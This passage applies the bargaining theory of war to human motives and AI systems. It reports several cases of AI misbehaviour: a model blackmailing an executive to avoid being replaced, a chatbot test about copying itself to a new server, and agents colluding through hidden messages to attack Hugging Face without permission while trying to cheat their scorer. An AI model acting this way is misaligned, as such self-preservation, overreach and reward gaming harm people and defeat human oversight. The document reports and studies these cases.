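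In *Why We Fight* (2022), the economist Christopher Blattman calls such motives, including vengeance, glory and status, "intangible incentives" and treats them as one of five ways in which bargaining breaks down. They do not all affect the bargaining range in the same way. Suppose the winner of a war gains standing worth 0.3 and the loser loses the same amount. The total is unchanged, so the range is as wide as before. But if onlookers admire the winner just as much and think only slightly less of the loser, who loses 0.05, war creates a net 0.25 in standing whoever wins. That exceeds a combined war cost of 0.2, so the range vanishes.

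A settlement can sometimes provide honor too, through an apology or a public ceremony. The two sides can bargain over these as well, so h should include only the satisfaction that no settlement could give.

None of this formally refutes the rationalist theory, because rational actors may have any goals. If h is greater than c for both sides, fighting wastes nothing by their own standards, so there is no inefficiency to explain. But a theorist can account for any war afterwards by supposing that h was large enough. The explanation therefore needs separate evidence that leaders wanted to fight even when they had nothing else to gain.

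The desire for revenge may also rest on a mistake. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, mention studies in which most people felt worse after retaliating. A leader who expects revenge to be worth 0.15 and finds it is worth −0.05 has misjudged the value of war, much as an overconfident leader does.

### Counting motives since 1648

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow (2010) argues that leaders have started more wars for standing than for security or wealth. He listed 94 wars between states since 1648 that killed at least 1,000 people and involved at least one great or rising power. He used histories and documents to judge who started each war and why. Some initiators had more than one motive, so he counted more motives than wars.

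| Motive | Number | Share of all motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

These numbers depend on one scholar's interpretation of what rulers wanted. Lebow tried to bias his classification against his own theory. He counted any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a war for security, and he gave security equal weight in 1914 although he thought standing mattered more. He counts 107 initiators in one passage and 120 in another, but this discrepancy is small compared with the gap between 62 and 19. He ran no significance tests, arguing that he had every relevant war and not a sample. That reasonably addresses concerns about sampling, but another historian might still classify the same wars differently. Lebow also acknowledges that he counted only the motives of those who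 started wars, and that security matters much more to their targets.

The larger problem for bargaining theory is that a motive does not explain why the two sides failed to make a deal. Lebow's account of standing can partly explain this. Rising powers wanted recognition from the great powers and won it by beating weak or declining states, so the victim could not simply grant it. His wars of revenge are a less clear case. Almost all of them were attempts to regain lost territory, which the two sides could in principle have divided, and loss aversion might have produced the same wars.

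A better example of fighting for its own sake comes from Germany in late 1918. Admiral Tirpitz and General Ludendorff opposed an armistice and called for a last battle on German soil. They did not expect to win it, but they wanted to save the country's honor. Germany signed an armistice instead.

Lebow also thinks that anger and the pursuit of honor make leaders dismiss risks. Nine wars in his list drew in most of the great powers, and the initiators lost all of them except the War of the Austrian Succession. But emotion could have contributed to these defeats either by making leaders misjudge the odds or by making them willing to fight when they knew the odds were poor.

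### Honor or reputation?

Psychologists regard the American South as having a culture of honor, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses respect. About a third of American presidents grew up there, and *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) uses this as something close to a natural experiment. International disputes under Southern presidents were about twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted about twice as long and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. To test whether chance could explain these differences, Dafoe and Caughey used permutation tests, in which they shuffled the label "Southern" among the presidents and counted how often a difference at least as large appeared.

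The comparison still rests on about forty presidents, who were not chosen at random. Dafoe and Caughey found that other features of Southern presidencies did not seem to account for the pattern, but leaders differ in many ways. One contributor to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-10* (2019) observed that scholars could explain Lyndon Johnson's escalation in Vietnam by his Southern origins, his beliefs about the sources of threats or his limited combat experience.

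A rationalist can also accept the result but deny that it has much to do with emotion. Dafoe and Caughey themselves interpret it as concern for a reputation for resolve, and such a reputation can be useful. According to War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, leaders considering starting a crisis judge from a target's past behaviour whether it will stand firm. Argentina's foreign minister spoke this way about the Falklands War in 1982, citing a history going back to the Suez crisis of 1956.

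Suppose a state would lose 25 by defending an island worth 10. If giving up the island would invite later challenges that brought losses of another 20, the state does better to defend it. An observer who knew only what the island was worth might conclude that the state had fought for honor.

A leader who wants only a useful reputation should stop fighting when nobody is watching or there is no future to protect, but one who wants honor or revenge should continue. Even the last battle of 1918 does not perfectly separate these motives, since some officers may have been thinking of the army's reputation in the next generation.

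### Revenge that keeps the peace

A country destroyed by a nuclear first strike gains nothing by striking back, so a leader who cared only about consequences might not retaliate, and an enemy who knew this might attack. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi argue that the threat of retaliation is credible anyway because everybody knows that people want revenge for its own sake. They argue that this desire evolved because it deters attackers, even though a person who wants revenge is not thinking about deterrence.

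Suppose A would gain 10 by attacking B, but if B then retaliated, B would lose another 5 and A would lose 50. If B places no value on revenge, it does not retaliate, so A attacks. If revenge is worth 8 to B, it will retaliate, and A would end up losing 40. A therefore does not attack, and B never has to retaliate.

This is consistent with the formula, in which a taste for fighting narrows the bargaining range, because B wants revenge only if A attacks. Until then, B has no desire to fight and A has more to fear from starting a war. Once one side has done serious harm, the other's desire for revenge does narrow the range. A reputation for vengefulness might also have helped the declining state in Fearon's model of preventive war, by making its threat to resist later demands believable.

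Vengefulness is private information, so leaders have reason to fake it. Richard Nixon told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war." He called this the madman theory, and it does not appear to have worked.

McDermott and colleagues distinguish anger from hatred. Angry people retaliate roughly in proportion to the harm and want the offender to behave better, so they may still make a deal. People who hate want the other side to suffer, whether or not it changes. McDermott and colleagues cite an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict by Halperin and colleagues, in which making people angry increased their support for compromise and making them feel hatred reduced it. Anger may therefore damage bargaining less than Lerner and Keltner's results on risk suggest.

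There is some evidence that people find revenge rewarding in itself. *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (Association for Psychological Science, 2011) describes a study in which Swiss researchers scanned the brains of people whose partners had just cheated them in a money game. While the victims considered punishing the cheats, activity rose in the caudate nucleus, an area that processes rewards. But wanting to punish a cheat in a laboratory is very different from ordering a nuclear strike, and no leader has ever had to decide whether to retaliate after one. McDermott and colleagues also concede that deterrence does not need a vengeful leader if the state has made its retaliation automatic.

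### Anger without feeling

An AI system could have something that affects its choices the way anger affects a person's, whether or not it feels anything. Only this effect on choices matters for bargaining theory.

The easiest way to look for such an effect is to tell a language model that it is angry or afraid. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments of this kind changed how models cooperated and bargained. But a model told that it is angry may act angrily simply because it is following instructions, so some researchers have altered models' internal activity instead.

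In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and identified the pattern distinctive to each emotion. They could then "steer" the model by adding the pattern for "angry" or "calm" to its activity while it worked on something else.

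In one test, the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials without steering, in 72 percent with moderate steering towards desperation and in none with the same amount towards calm. Slight steering towards anger also made blackmail more common. With strong steering towards anger, the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer threaten to reveal it.

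That last response looks like revenge, since the model hurt the executive and gained nothing. But it appeared under strong artificial steering, in an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers did not use the released version because it recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. They also found that the emotion patterns mostly reflect what the model is writing at the moment and do not persist like a mood. A model might still hold a grudge by rereading the record of an injury, but erasing the record could end the grudge.

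In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered smaller models in seven types of game. One was an auction in which losing bidders also pay, so people keep raising their bids to avoid a loss. In people, anger tends to prolong this escalation and fear tends to shorten it. Steering changed the models' choices, but the effects were often unstable and sometimes the opposite of those seen in people.

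Some of the steering may not have worked as intended. When Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to name their emotion, steering towards fear made "fear" the most likely answer in at most 7 of 88 layers, compared with up to 29 for anger. The fear results may therefore be poor evidence of how a frightened person's reasoning would carry over to a model.

Neither experiment measured how many points a model would give up to punish someone. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 1,159 people and 4,068 agents based on four language models. Each participant saw someone divide 30 points with a third person. The participant had 10 points and could wipe out the divider's earnings by spending between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round. The game was anonymous and happened only once, so participants could not build a reputation by punishing.

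The models punished more often than people did, and the cost of punishing affected their choices less. People punished more as the split became more unfair, while the models punished heavily even when the split was 16 points to 14. Both people and models punished more when they were asked to rate their emotions before deciding, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. Cost affected the reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, more than the other models, but their emotion ratings were still the best predictor of their choices.

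In the bargaining model's terms, these agents behaved as if h were large and c hardly mattered. The comparison has limits, because the points had no value to a model and asking a model about emotion may suggest that emotion should affect its choice. The participants were also bystanders, so Liu and colleagues tested whether models enforce a norm, not whether they take revenge for harm to themselves.

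*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested retaliation more directly and found no clear evidence of it. Agents contributed to a common pool over several rounds and could pay to punish one another. Those that received more punishment in one round did not consistently deal out more in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and +0.12 for models of every size. The option to punish also slightly reduced the agents' contributions, whereas it raises people's considerably. The game was about points, so models might still retaliate in a crisis full of threats and insults, but the result suggests that they do not strike back automatically as people often do.

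Developers could still build an AI system that retaliates against any attack, whatever the consequences. The system would need only an instruction to do so, not anger, and it would deter a rival who could read the instruction and believed the system would follow it. But once an attack had happened, the system's owner would gain nothing from retaliation and might switch the system off. If the owner had made it impossible to switch off so that rivals would believe the threat, a false alarm could start a war that nobody wanted.

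## Evolved group aggression and what AI systems inherit of it

Revenge may explain why an injured person fights, but a war needs many people to fight together, most of whom have no personal quarrel with the enemy. Each risks death for gains that go largely to others. Evolutionary accounts try to explain how people became capable of coalitional aggression, in which members of one group act together to attack another. If natural selection produced this capacity, AI systems might lack it, or they might learn parts of it from human writing.

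### Killing when it is safe

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham proposed the imbalance-of-power hypothesis in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* (1999). It holds that natural selection favours killing members of neighbouring groups when the attackers run little risk. Such chances arise where groups defend territories and their members travel in parties of changing size, so that a large party sometimes meets a lone rival. Chimpanzees and many hunter-gatherers live this way. Attackers lose almost nothing by fighting in these conditions, so even animals that could negotiate would have little to negotiate about.

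Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, predict that groups of nomadic hunter-gatherers living among other such groups will be continually hostile, attack only when it is safe, and benefit from attacking. On this account, people never evolved a willingness to die for their group, and soldiers charge machine guns because their culture rewards courage and punishes desertion.

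### When joining a war party pays

Tooby and Cosmides (1988), in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, treat war mainly as a problem of cooperation. They argue that selection favours joining an attack, almost regardless of how many attackers die, when victory is certain, nobody knows in advance who will die, the victors share the gains fairly, and the survivors take over the dead men's opportunities to have children.

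Suppose ten men share ten units of reproductive opportunity and can win two more by raiding a weaker group. If none of them dies, each ends up with 1.2 units. If four die, the six survivors have 2 units each, so a man who joins with a 60 percent chance of surviving can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units, the same average as if no one had died.

This reasoning doesn't apply to women, because other women cannot make up for the births lost when a woman dies. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect men to be more willing to go to war. They also expect troops to panic once death looks certain for some of them. In large crowds, they expect people to feel invincible, because anyone with hundreds of allies in the distant past would nearly always have won. That would be another evolutionary source of overconfidence.

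The calculation assumes that children do nearly as well without their fathers. It also leaves out the danger, which Tooby and Cosmides acknowledge, that a victory with heavy losses can leave a group too weak to resist its other neighbours. Somebody must also stop members from sharing the gains without sharing the risk. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the men with most to gain do this with threats, which take little effort if nobody defies them.

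### Altruism and hostility that evolve together

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) showed how people might have evolved to take the risks that Wrangham attributes to culture. In its simulation, each person is either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or "parochial", meaning hostile to them. Only parochial altruists fight, since parochial people who are selfish will not risk their lives for the group.

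Altruism and parochialism both leave the individual worse off. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of the group share, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. A parochial person misses the gains from peaceful dealings with other groups.

Each generation, every group meets another. The meeting is more likely to be hostile if the two groups have more parochial members. The probability that a hostile meeting turns into war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. If the shares are 70 and 40 percent, a hostile meeting has a 30 percent chance of turning into war. War kills 14 percent of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, 75 percent of the losing group's remaining members also die, and the winners' children take their places.

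A parochial altruist would have more children by switching to another type, even allowing for the greater risk that the group would then lose a war. The type survives because groups with many parochial altruists replace groups with few. Neither trait could have spread without the other. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
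| Parochial altruists in the population | 4% | About 67% |
| Meetings between groups that are hostile | 24% | About 75% |

A population could move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and could also return to peace. Larger groups and more migration made groups more alike, which reduced both war and the number of parochial altruists.

Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found the genes in their model, so they have shown only that such a predisposition could have evolved. They add that people can also learn these behaviours from one another, and that teaching can readily redirect or override hostility to outsiders. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* describes the evidence that kindness to one's own group and hostility to others go together as mixed.

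### Chimpanzee raids

Chimpanzees fit the imbalance-of-power hypothesis well. In the attacks that Wrangham and Glowacki reviewed, several males typically caught a lone male or a mother with her infant. The killers' worst known wounds were scratches, while their victims suffered broken bones and torn chests. Communities that killed their neighbours often gained land or mates. Researchers have seen no sign that chimpanzees reward those who join raids or punish those who stay away, so the raids seem not to require the enforcement that Tooby and Cosmides describe.

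The killings also occur in chimpanzee communities that researchers have neither fed nor accustomed to people, which counts against some critics' suspicion that human feeding and observation caused the violence. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports one such killing in open, dry country in Tanzania, where the attackers greatly outnumbered their victim.

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and in 2012 Wrangham and Glowacki knew of no lethal attacks between their groups. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* has since described the death of an infant after a coalition from another group attacked its mother and the two became separated. This single event did not resemble a chimpanzee raid. We therefore can't infer how early humans behaved from their kinship with apes. Wrangham and Glowacki instead base their argument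 on the claim that chimpanzees and hunter-gatherers faced similar opportunities.

### How warlike were mobile foragers?

In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (2013), Fry and Söderberg examined every killing in the best early descriptions of 21 nomadic forager societies. They expected little war, because such bands have no leaders who can order people to fight, few goods worth stealing, and relatives in neighbouring bands. One society, the Tiwi of Australia, accounted for nearly half of the 148 lethal events.

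| | All 21 societies | Tiwi | Other 20 societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal events | 148 | 69 | 79 |
| One killer and one victim | 55% | 44% | 64% |
| Dispute between different groups | About a third | Over half | About 15% |

In ten of the societies, no lethal event had more than one killer. Typical motives were jealousy, insults and revenge on a particular murderer. Fry and Söderberg conclude that most of the killings were homicides rather than acts of war.

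Wrangham and Glowacki had already objected to how earlier surveys defined war and chose their societies. They count any attack by a coalition on a member of another group as war, even an ambush of one man. They also exclude foragers who live beside farmers, such as the Mbuti, the Semang and the !Kung, because evidence from these groups cannot show how foragers treated one another when all their neighbours were foragers. This exclusion would remove the Mbuti and the Semang from Fry and Söderberg's sample, where they are two of the three societies with no killings.

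In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), Bowles denied having claimed that war was pervasive in human evolution. His model with Choi depends instead on how many people died in war, which Fry and Söderberg did not measure. A society could have few wars relative to its murders and still lose enough people in war to affect evolution. In the model's warlike state, war kills 3.6 percent of the population each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate more than three times as high, based on archaeology and descriptions of recent foragers.

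Archaeological evidence cannot easily settle how common raiding was among early foragers. An arrowhead in a skeleton is good evidence of a killing, but it rarely identifies the killer's group, so the victim could have died in a war or a murder. The record makes it hard to believe that early foragers never raided one another, but it does not show that they did so often enough to produce the self-sacrifice in Choi and Bowles's model.

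### The argument that AI has no such drives

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Among our ancestors the two went together, since cleverness helped a primate gain rank and have offspring. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals. Male elephants fight for dominance because the strongest get to mate, while female elephants, which are just as intelligent, live in cooperative groups. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to want power, though they do expect people to use AI as a weapon.

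One reply is that an AI system needs no inherited drive, because staying in operation and controlling resources would help it achieve almost any goal. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive. The example behind his remark is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a test in which a chatbot was told to pursue its goal at all costs and was told how it might copy itself to a new server.

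The argument does not depend on that example, and it answers Zador and LeCun's claim that a takeover needs a lust for power. But an AI system that wanted resources only for their usefulness would prefer a good settlement to a damaging war. It would fight for the reasons in Fearon's theory, or because it was so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting, like a party of chimpanzees that has cornered a lone rival. It would not hate outsiders, so hatred would not narrow the bargaining range.

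Processes other than natural selection could also favour group aggression. If a developer ran competing teams of AI agents, copied the winners and deleted the losers, teams that fought well would spread, much as such groups do in Choi and Bowles's simulation. If every member of a team were a copy of the same agent, altruists would have no selfish teammates to outcompete them.

### Group bias learned from text

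Another reply to Zador and LeCun is that language models learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve, and so might absorb human group loyalties. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and used software to classify each as positive, negative or neutral. They also classified human sentences from the web, and sentences from models they had trained further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The table shows how much higher the odds of a positive sentence were after "We are" than after "They are", and how much higher the odds of a negative sentence were after "They are" than after "We are".

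| Source of the sentences | Positive after "We are" | Negative after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| People writing on the web | +68% | +69% |
| Language models | +93% | +115% |
| Models chosen for partisan training, before it | +86% | +82% |
| The same models after partisan training | +361% | +550% |

The partisan training shows that models can learn this bias from text, but it also suggests a remedy. When Hu and colleagues removed the positive "We are" and negative "They are" sentences from the partisan posts, training a small model on the rest left it about as biased as before, or less so. Models trained to follow instructions were less negative about "them" than comparable models without that training.

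These results are weak evidence of loyalty, however. On the web, "We are" often introduces a company praising its own staff, and the model has no group of its own to which "we" could refer. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, came closer to testing loyalty by assigning models an identity. The models then showed as much bias against the other group as favouritism towards their own.

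In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' choices instead of their wording. They sorted 64 agents into two groups with no other differences, and asked each agent to divide points between two others by picking one of 13 options. An option that gave one recipient more always gave the other less. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents favoured the member of their own group, as people do in the same experiment. The agents did this at all three of the rates tested for how much one recipient lost when the other gained.

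But the bias vanished when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm the models learned in training, to treat humans fairly. If they are right, this kind of group bias is more dangerous between AI systems than between AI systems and people, at least while the systems can correctly identify who is human.

### What an agent would pay to harm outsiders

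A soldier gives up something to hurt the enemy, whereas Wang's agents only divided points between others. Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous, and each unit they spent took three from that person. Participants punished members of another language group more heavily for treating someone from the participants' own group badly. Liu and colleagues' language models also paid to punish unfairness, but that experiment had no rival groups.

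A direct test would offer AI agents the same three-to-one trade, in which they give up one point to make an outsider who had done nothing wrong lose three. An agent that cared only about its own points would never accept. To accept, an agent would have to value each point the outsider lost at more than a third of a point of its own.

That much spite would halve the bargaining range in the 100-dollar game, where war is worth 30 dollars to each player. If each player also counts every dollar the other ends up with as a loss of a third of a dollar, war is worth only 30 − 10 = 20 dollars to each. A 40-dollar share is also worth 20 dollars, because the opponent's 60 dollars count as a loss of 20. Each player therefore needs more than 40 dollars to prefer a deal to war, and the bargaining range shrinks from 40 dollars to 20. If each minded the other's dollars as much as it valued its own, no split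 would be better for both than war.

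## The unitary actor and AI systems made of many parts

In the models so far, each side is a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. Governments contain people who want different things and gain or lose unequally from a war, and AI systems may be just as divided. These divisions can cause wars that a unitary actor would avoid, but they can also help an actor get better terms.

### Leaders who bear few of the costs

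Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, define political bias as the share of a war's gains that goes to the person who decides on it, divided by the share of the losses that this person bears. A leader who takes half of the gains and bears a tenth of the losses has a bias of 0.5/0.1 = 5. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1 and weighs a war as the whole country would.

Suppose two countries each have wealth worth 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country can expect to lose 10 on average, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to keep the peace. For a leader with a bias of 5, war is worth:

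0.5 × (0.5 × 40) − 0.1 × (10 + 0.5 × 40) = 10 − 3 = 7

The leader gains 7 from war on average, while everyone else in the country loses 17. If the leader also keeps half of any payment for peace, the rival must pay 14 to match that gain of 7. The table shows how the necessary payment rises with the leader's bias.

| Leader's bias | Smallest payment that prevents an attack | Result if the rival is unbiased |
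|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Peace |
| 2 | 5 | Peace, and the rival pays |
| 3 | 10 | Peace, and the rival pays all it is willing to |
| 5 | 14 | War |

This war happens even though both leaders know the odds and could sign an enforceable treaty. Bias has a smaller effect in Fearon's model. In the 100-dollar game, a leader with a bias of 5 would count the 20-dollar cost of war as 4 dollars and would want at least 46 dollars instead of 30. This narrows the bargaining range from 40 dollars to 24 but does not close it. In Jackson and Morelli's model the range can close, because the leader also avoids most of the country's losses in a defeat.

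In Jackson and Morelli's model, two unbiased leaders never fight if they can make enforceable payments to each other. Their paper "Political Bias and War" suggests that this is why democracies rarely fight one another, assuming that democratic leaders are usually less biased. Two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war.

An AI system might be more biased than any human leader. If it controlled the gains from a war but did not depend on the people and cities the war destroyed, it would bear almost none of the losses. Its owners could be biased too, since a company might keep the profits from an aggressive agent while the public suffered the retaliation.

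### When the parts want different things

The parts of an actor may rank its options differently even if each part bears its fair share of the costs. Suppose an actor has three parts with one vote each, and it can settle, fight or stall.

| Component | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle | Fight | Stall |
| 2 | Fight | Stall | Settle |
| 3 | Stall | Settle | Fight |

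Each ranking makes sense by itself. Component 1, for example, ranks a deal first and prefers fighting now to giving the rival time to grow stronger. But two of the three components prefer settling to fighting, two prefer fighting to stalling, and two prefer stalling to settling. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no component's do. The French mathematician Condorcet described this possibility in the eighteenth century.

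The actor's choice then depends on the order of the votes. One majority would rather accept the rival's offer than fight, another would rather stall than accept it, and a third would rather fight than stall. If the components first choose between settling and fighting, and then between the winner and stalling, they stall. If they start with fighting and stalling, they settle, and if they start with stalling and settling, they fight. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose between peace and war, and the actor has no stable reservation value.

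A better offer might end the cycle if it led component 2 to prefer settling to stalling, because settling would then beat both alternatives. But a rival that sees only the actor's collective decisions may not know which component it has to persuade.

Most disagreements do not produce a cycle. Suppose a player in the 100-dollar game has three components that differ only in the least they would accept: 35, 45 and 60 dollars. A majority will accept any offer of 45 dollars or more, so the group behaves like a unitary actor with the middle component's reservation value. A cycle can arise only if the components disagree about more than the price, such as whether delay is worse than war.

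### Parts that act without permission

A government may sign a deal that it means to keep and then fail to control its own forces. In 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army began the conquest of Manchuria without approval from the cabinet in Tokyo. A rival that fears this faces a commitment problem even if the balance of power is steady and the leader who made the promise intends to keep it.

The risk that at least one agent breaks a truce grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking it, and they decide independently, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Identical copies would probably not decide independently. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 would break the truce in exactly the same circumstances, the chance of a breach is only 0.1 percent, but if one occurred, every agent would attack at once.

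The victim also has to judge whether the attack was ordered. If it cannot tell, it may retaliate against the whole actor, including the parts that wanted peace.

### How division can strengthen a bargainer

Internal division can help an actor by making its concessions harder to obtain. The economist Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. If a legislature must ratify any agreement, the negotiator can truthfully say that it will reject a small offer, so a rival who wants a deal has to offer more.

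In the 100-dollar game, both players prefer a split to war if it gives A between 30 and 70 dollars. If they settle halfway, A gets 50. If A's legislature rejects anything below 50 dollars, the range shrinks to between 50 and 70, and settling halfway gives A 60. If the legislature insisted on 75 dollars, B would prefer to fight. The players would also fail to agree if both had legislatures that insisted on at least 55 dollars.

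Tarar's *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (2001) analyses a model in which both negotiators face domestic constraints. If one is highly constrained and the other only slightly or moderately, the highly constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the other gets a worse one. But the opposite can happen when information is incomplete. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate how stubborn their legislatures are.

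Meunier and her co-authors apply Schelling's idea to trade talks between the European Union and the United States, and argue that the EU often succeeds because its institutions constrain its negotiators. The EU also has a very large market, which would give it bargaining power whatever its institutions.

A country can get a similar advantage by choosing a leader who is more willing to go to war than its citizens are. In the example above, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 receives a payment of 10 from an unbiased rival. If its leader were also unbiased, there would be peace but no payment. If both countries choose leaders with a bias of 3, they fight and each loses 10 on average.

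Uncertainty makes this strategy more dangerous. Suppose the winner of a war turns out to gain 60 instead of 40. A leader with a bias of 3 would then want a payment of almost 17, while an unbiased rival would still pay only 10. Jackson and Morelli show that a country may accept this risk of war if it thinks the larger gain is unlikely enough.

Owners of AI systems could use both methods. They could require their own approval for every deal, or build a negotiating agent that is more willing to fight than they are. If a rival can inspect the agent's instructions, the owner can prove that the agent has no authority to accept less than 50 dollars, whereas a diplomat can only claim to have such a limit. The proof would be useless if the owner could secretly overrule the agent.

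### Is the simplification good enough?

All models leave things out, so the existence of factions does not by itself refute a model that omits them. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. Bargaining theorists can defend the unitary actor assumption in the same way. If a government's internal quarrels normally end in a single policy, a model that ignores them may still predict what the government does.

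This defence depends on how accurate the predictions are, and Jackson and Morelli's model makes different ones. It predicts that two states with biased enough leaders will go to war even with full information and enforceable treaties, when two unitary states would not. It also predicts that biased leaders will attack at worse odds. With the numbers used above and no payments, an unbiased leader attacks only if the chance of winning is above 62.5 percent, while a leader with a bias of 5 attacks if it is above 21 percent.

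Jackson and Morelli think this may explain why democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies. That pattern is only weak evidence for their model, since democracies may also win because they are richer or have stronger allies. The unitary assumption should work best when the person who decides on war bears a fair share of the costs and controls everyone who could start one.

### What a composite AI actor can be made of

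These conditions may be harder to meet for AI systems than for governments. An AI actor can be made of parts in several ways, and each creates different difficulties.

| Composite actor | What can divide it | What can go wrong in bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Different instructions, tasks and information | Many copies break a deal at the same moment |
| A team of different models | Different training and goals | Majority votes form a cycle, or one member acts alone |
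| An AI system and its human owners | Different shares of the gains and costs | The system starts a fight that its owners pay for, or they reject a deal it has made |
| One model whose aims vary with context | The wording of a request and what came before it | The model accepts an offer in one run and refuses it in the next |

The last kind has no close human equivalent. The experiments on preferences described earlier suggest that current language models are partly like this, since no single ranking accounts for their choices. An opponent could exploit this by rewording a poor offer until some run of the model accepted it. If each run had a 20 percent chance of accepting, the chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts would be 89 percent.

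The owner could protect the model with a form of ratification, in which three separate runs must agree before an offer is accepted. If the runs chose independently, each attempt would have a 0.8 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded would be 8 percent. But this would not help much against wording that misled every run in the same way.

### Serving owners who disagree

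An AI system with several owners needs a rule for whose wishes come first. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, looked for rules on the Pareto frontier, where no owner can gain unless another loses. Harsanyi had shown that a system following such a rule gives each owner's interests a fixed weight if the owners share the same beliefs. Critch and Russell proved that if the owners' beliefs differ, the system must instead shift priority over time towards the owners whose beliefs best predicted what it has observed.

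In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can offer both of them that much.

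Under the theorem, the system must multiply each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner assigned to everything observed so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of 9 to 1. After three independent observations of this kind, the ratio would be 729 to 1. An owner who keeps predicting badly loses almost all influence, but all owners accept the rule at the start because each expects to be right.

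A system that follows this rule does not behave like an actor with fixed preferences. Suppose it bargains for two owners, one who would accept 35 dollars and another who insists on 55. As evidence shifts priority from one owner to the other, the system's reservation value, the least it will accept, may change even though neither owner's preferences have. A rival relying on the reservation value it learned a year ago could now make an offer that the system refuses.

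The same reasoning suggests that rivals might be able to use their disagreements to make peace. In the 100-dollar game, two players who are each 75 percent sure of winning each demand at least 55 dollars. Suppose they agree to hold a military exercise, after which the winner will get 65 dollars and the loser 35. If each is 75 percent sure of winning the exercise, each expects 0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 35 = 57.50 dollars, more than the 55 dollars each expects from war.

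The loser will keep this agreement only if the exercise has lowered its estimated chance of winning a war to 55 percent or less. Critch and Russell similarly note that owners must still be willing to uphold a contract after its bets have been settled. They also assume that the owners know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Owners with private information would have to share it before the theorem applied. Critch mainly wanted to make shared AI systems attractive enough that nations would not race to build separate ones.

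### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone's permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and the attackers came from this group. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were looking for a way to cheat the program that would score them, and most of those that joined the attack at its busiest time did so to learn how that program worked.

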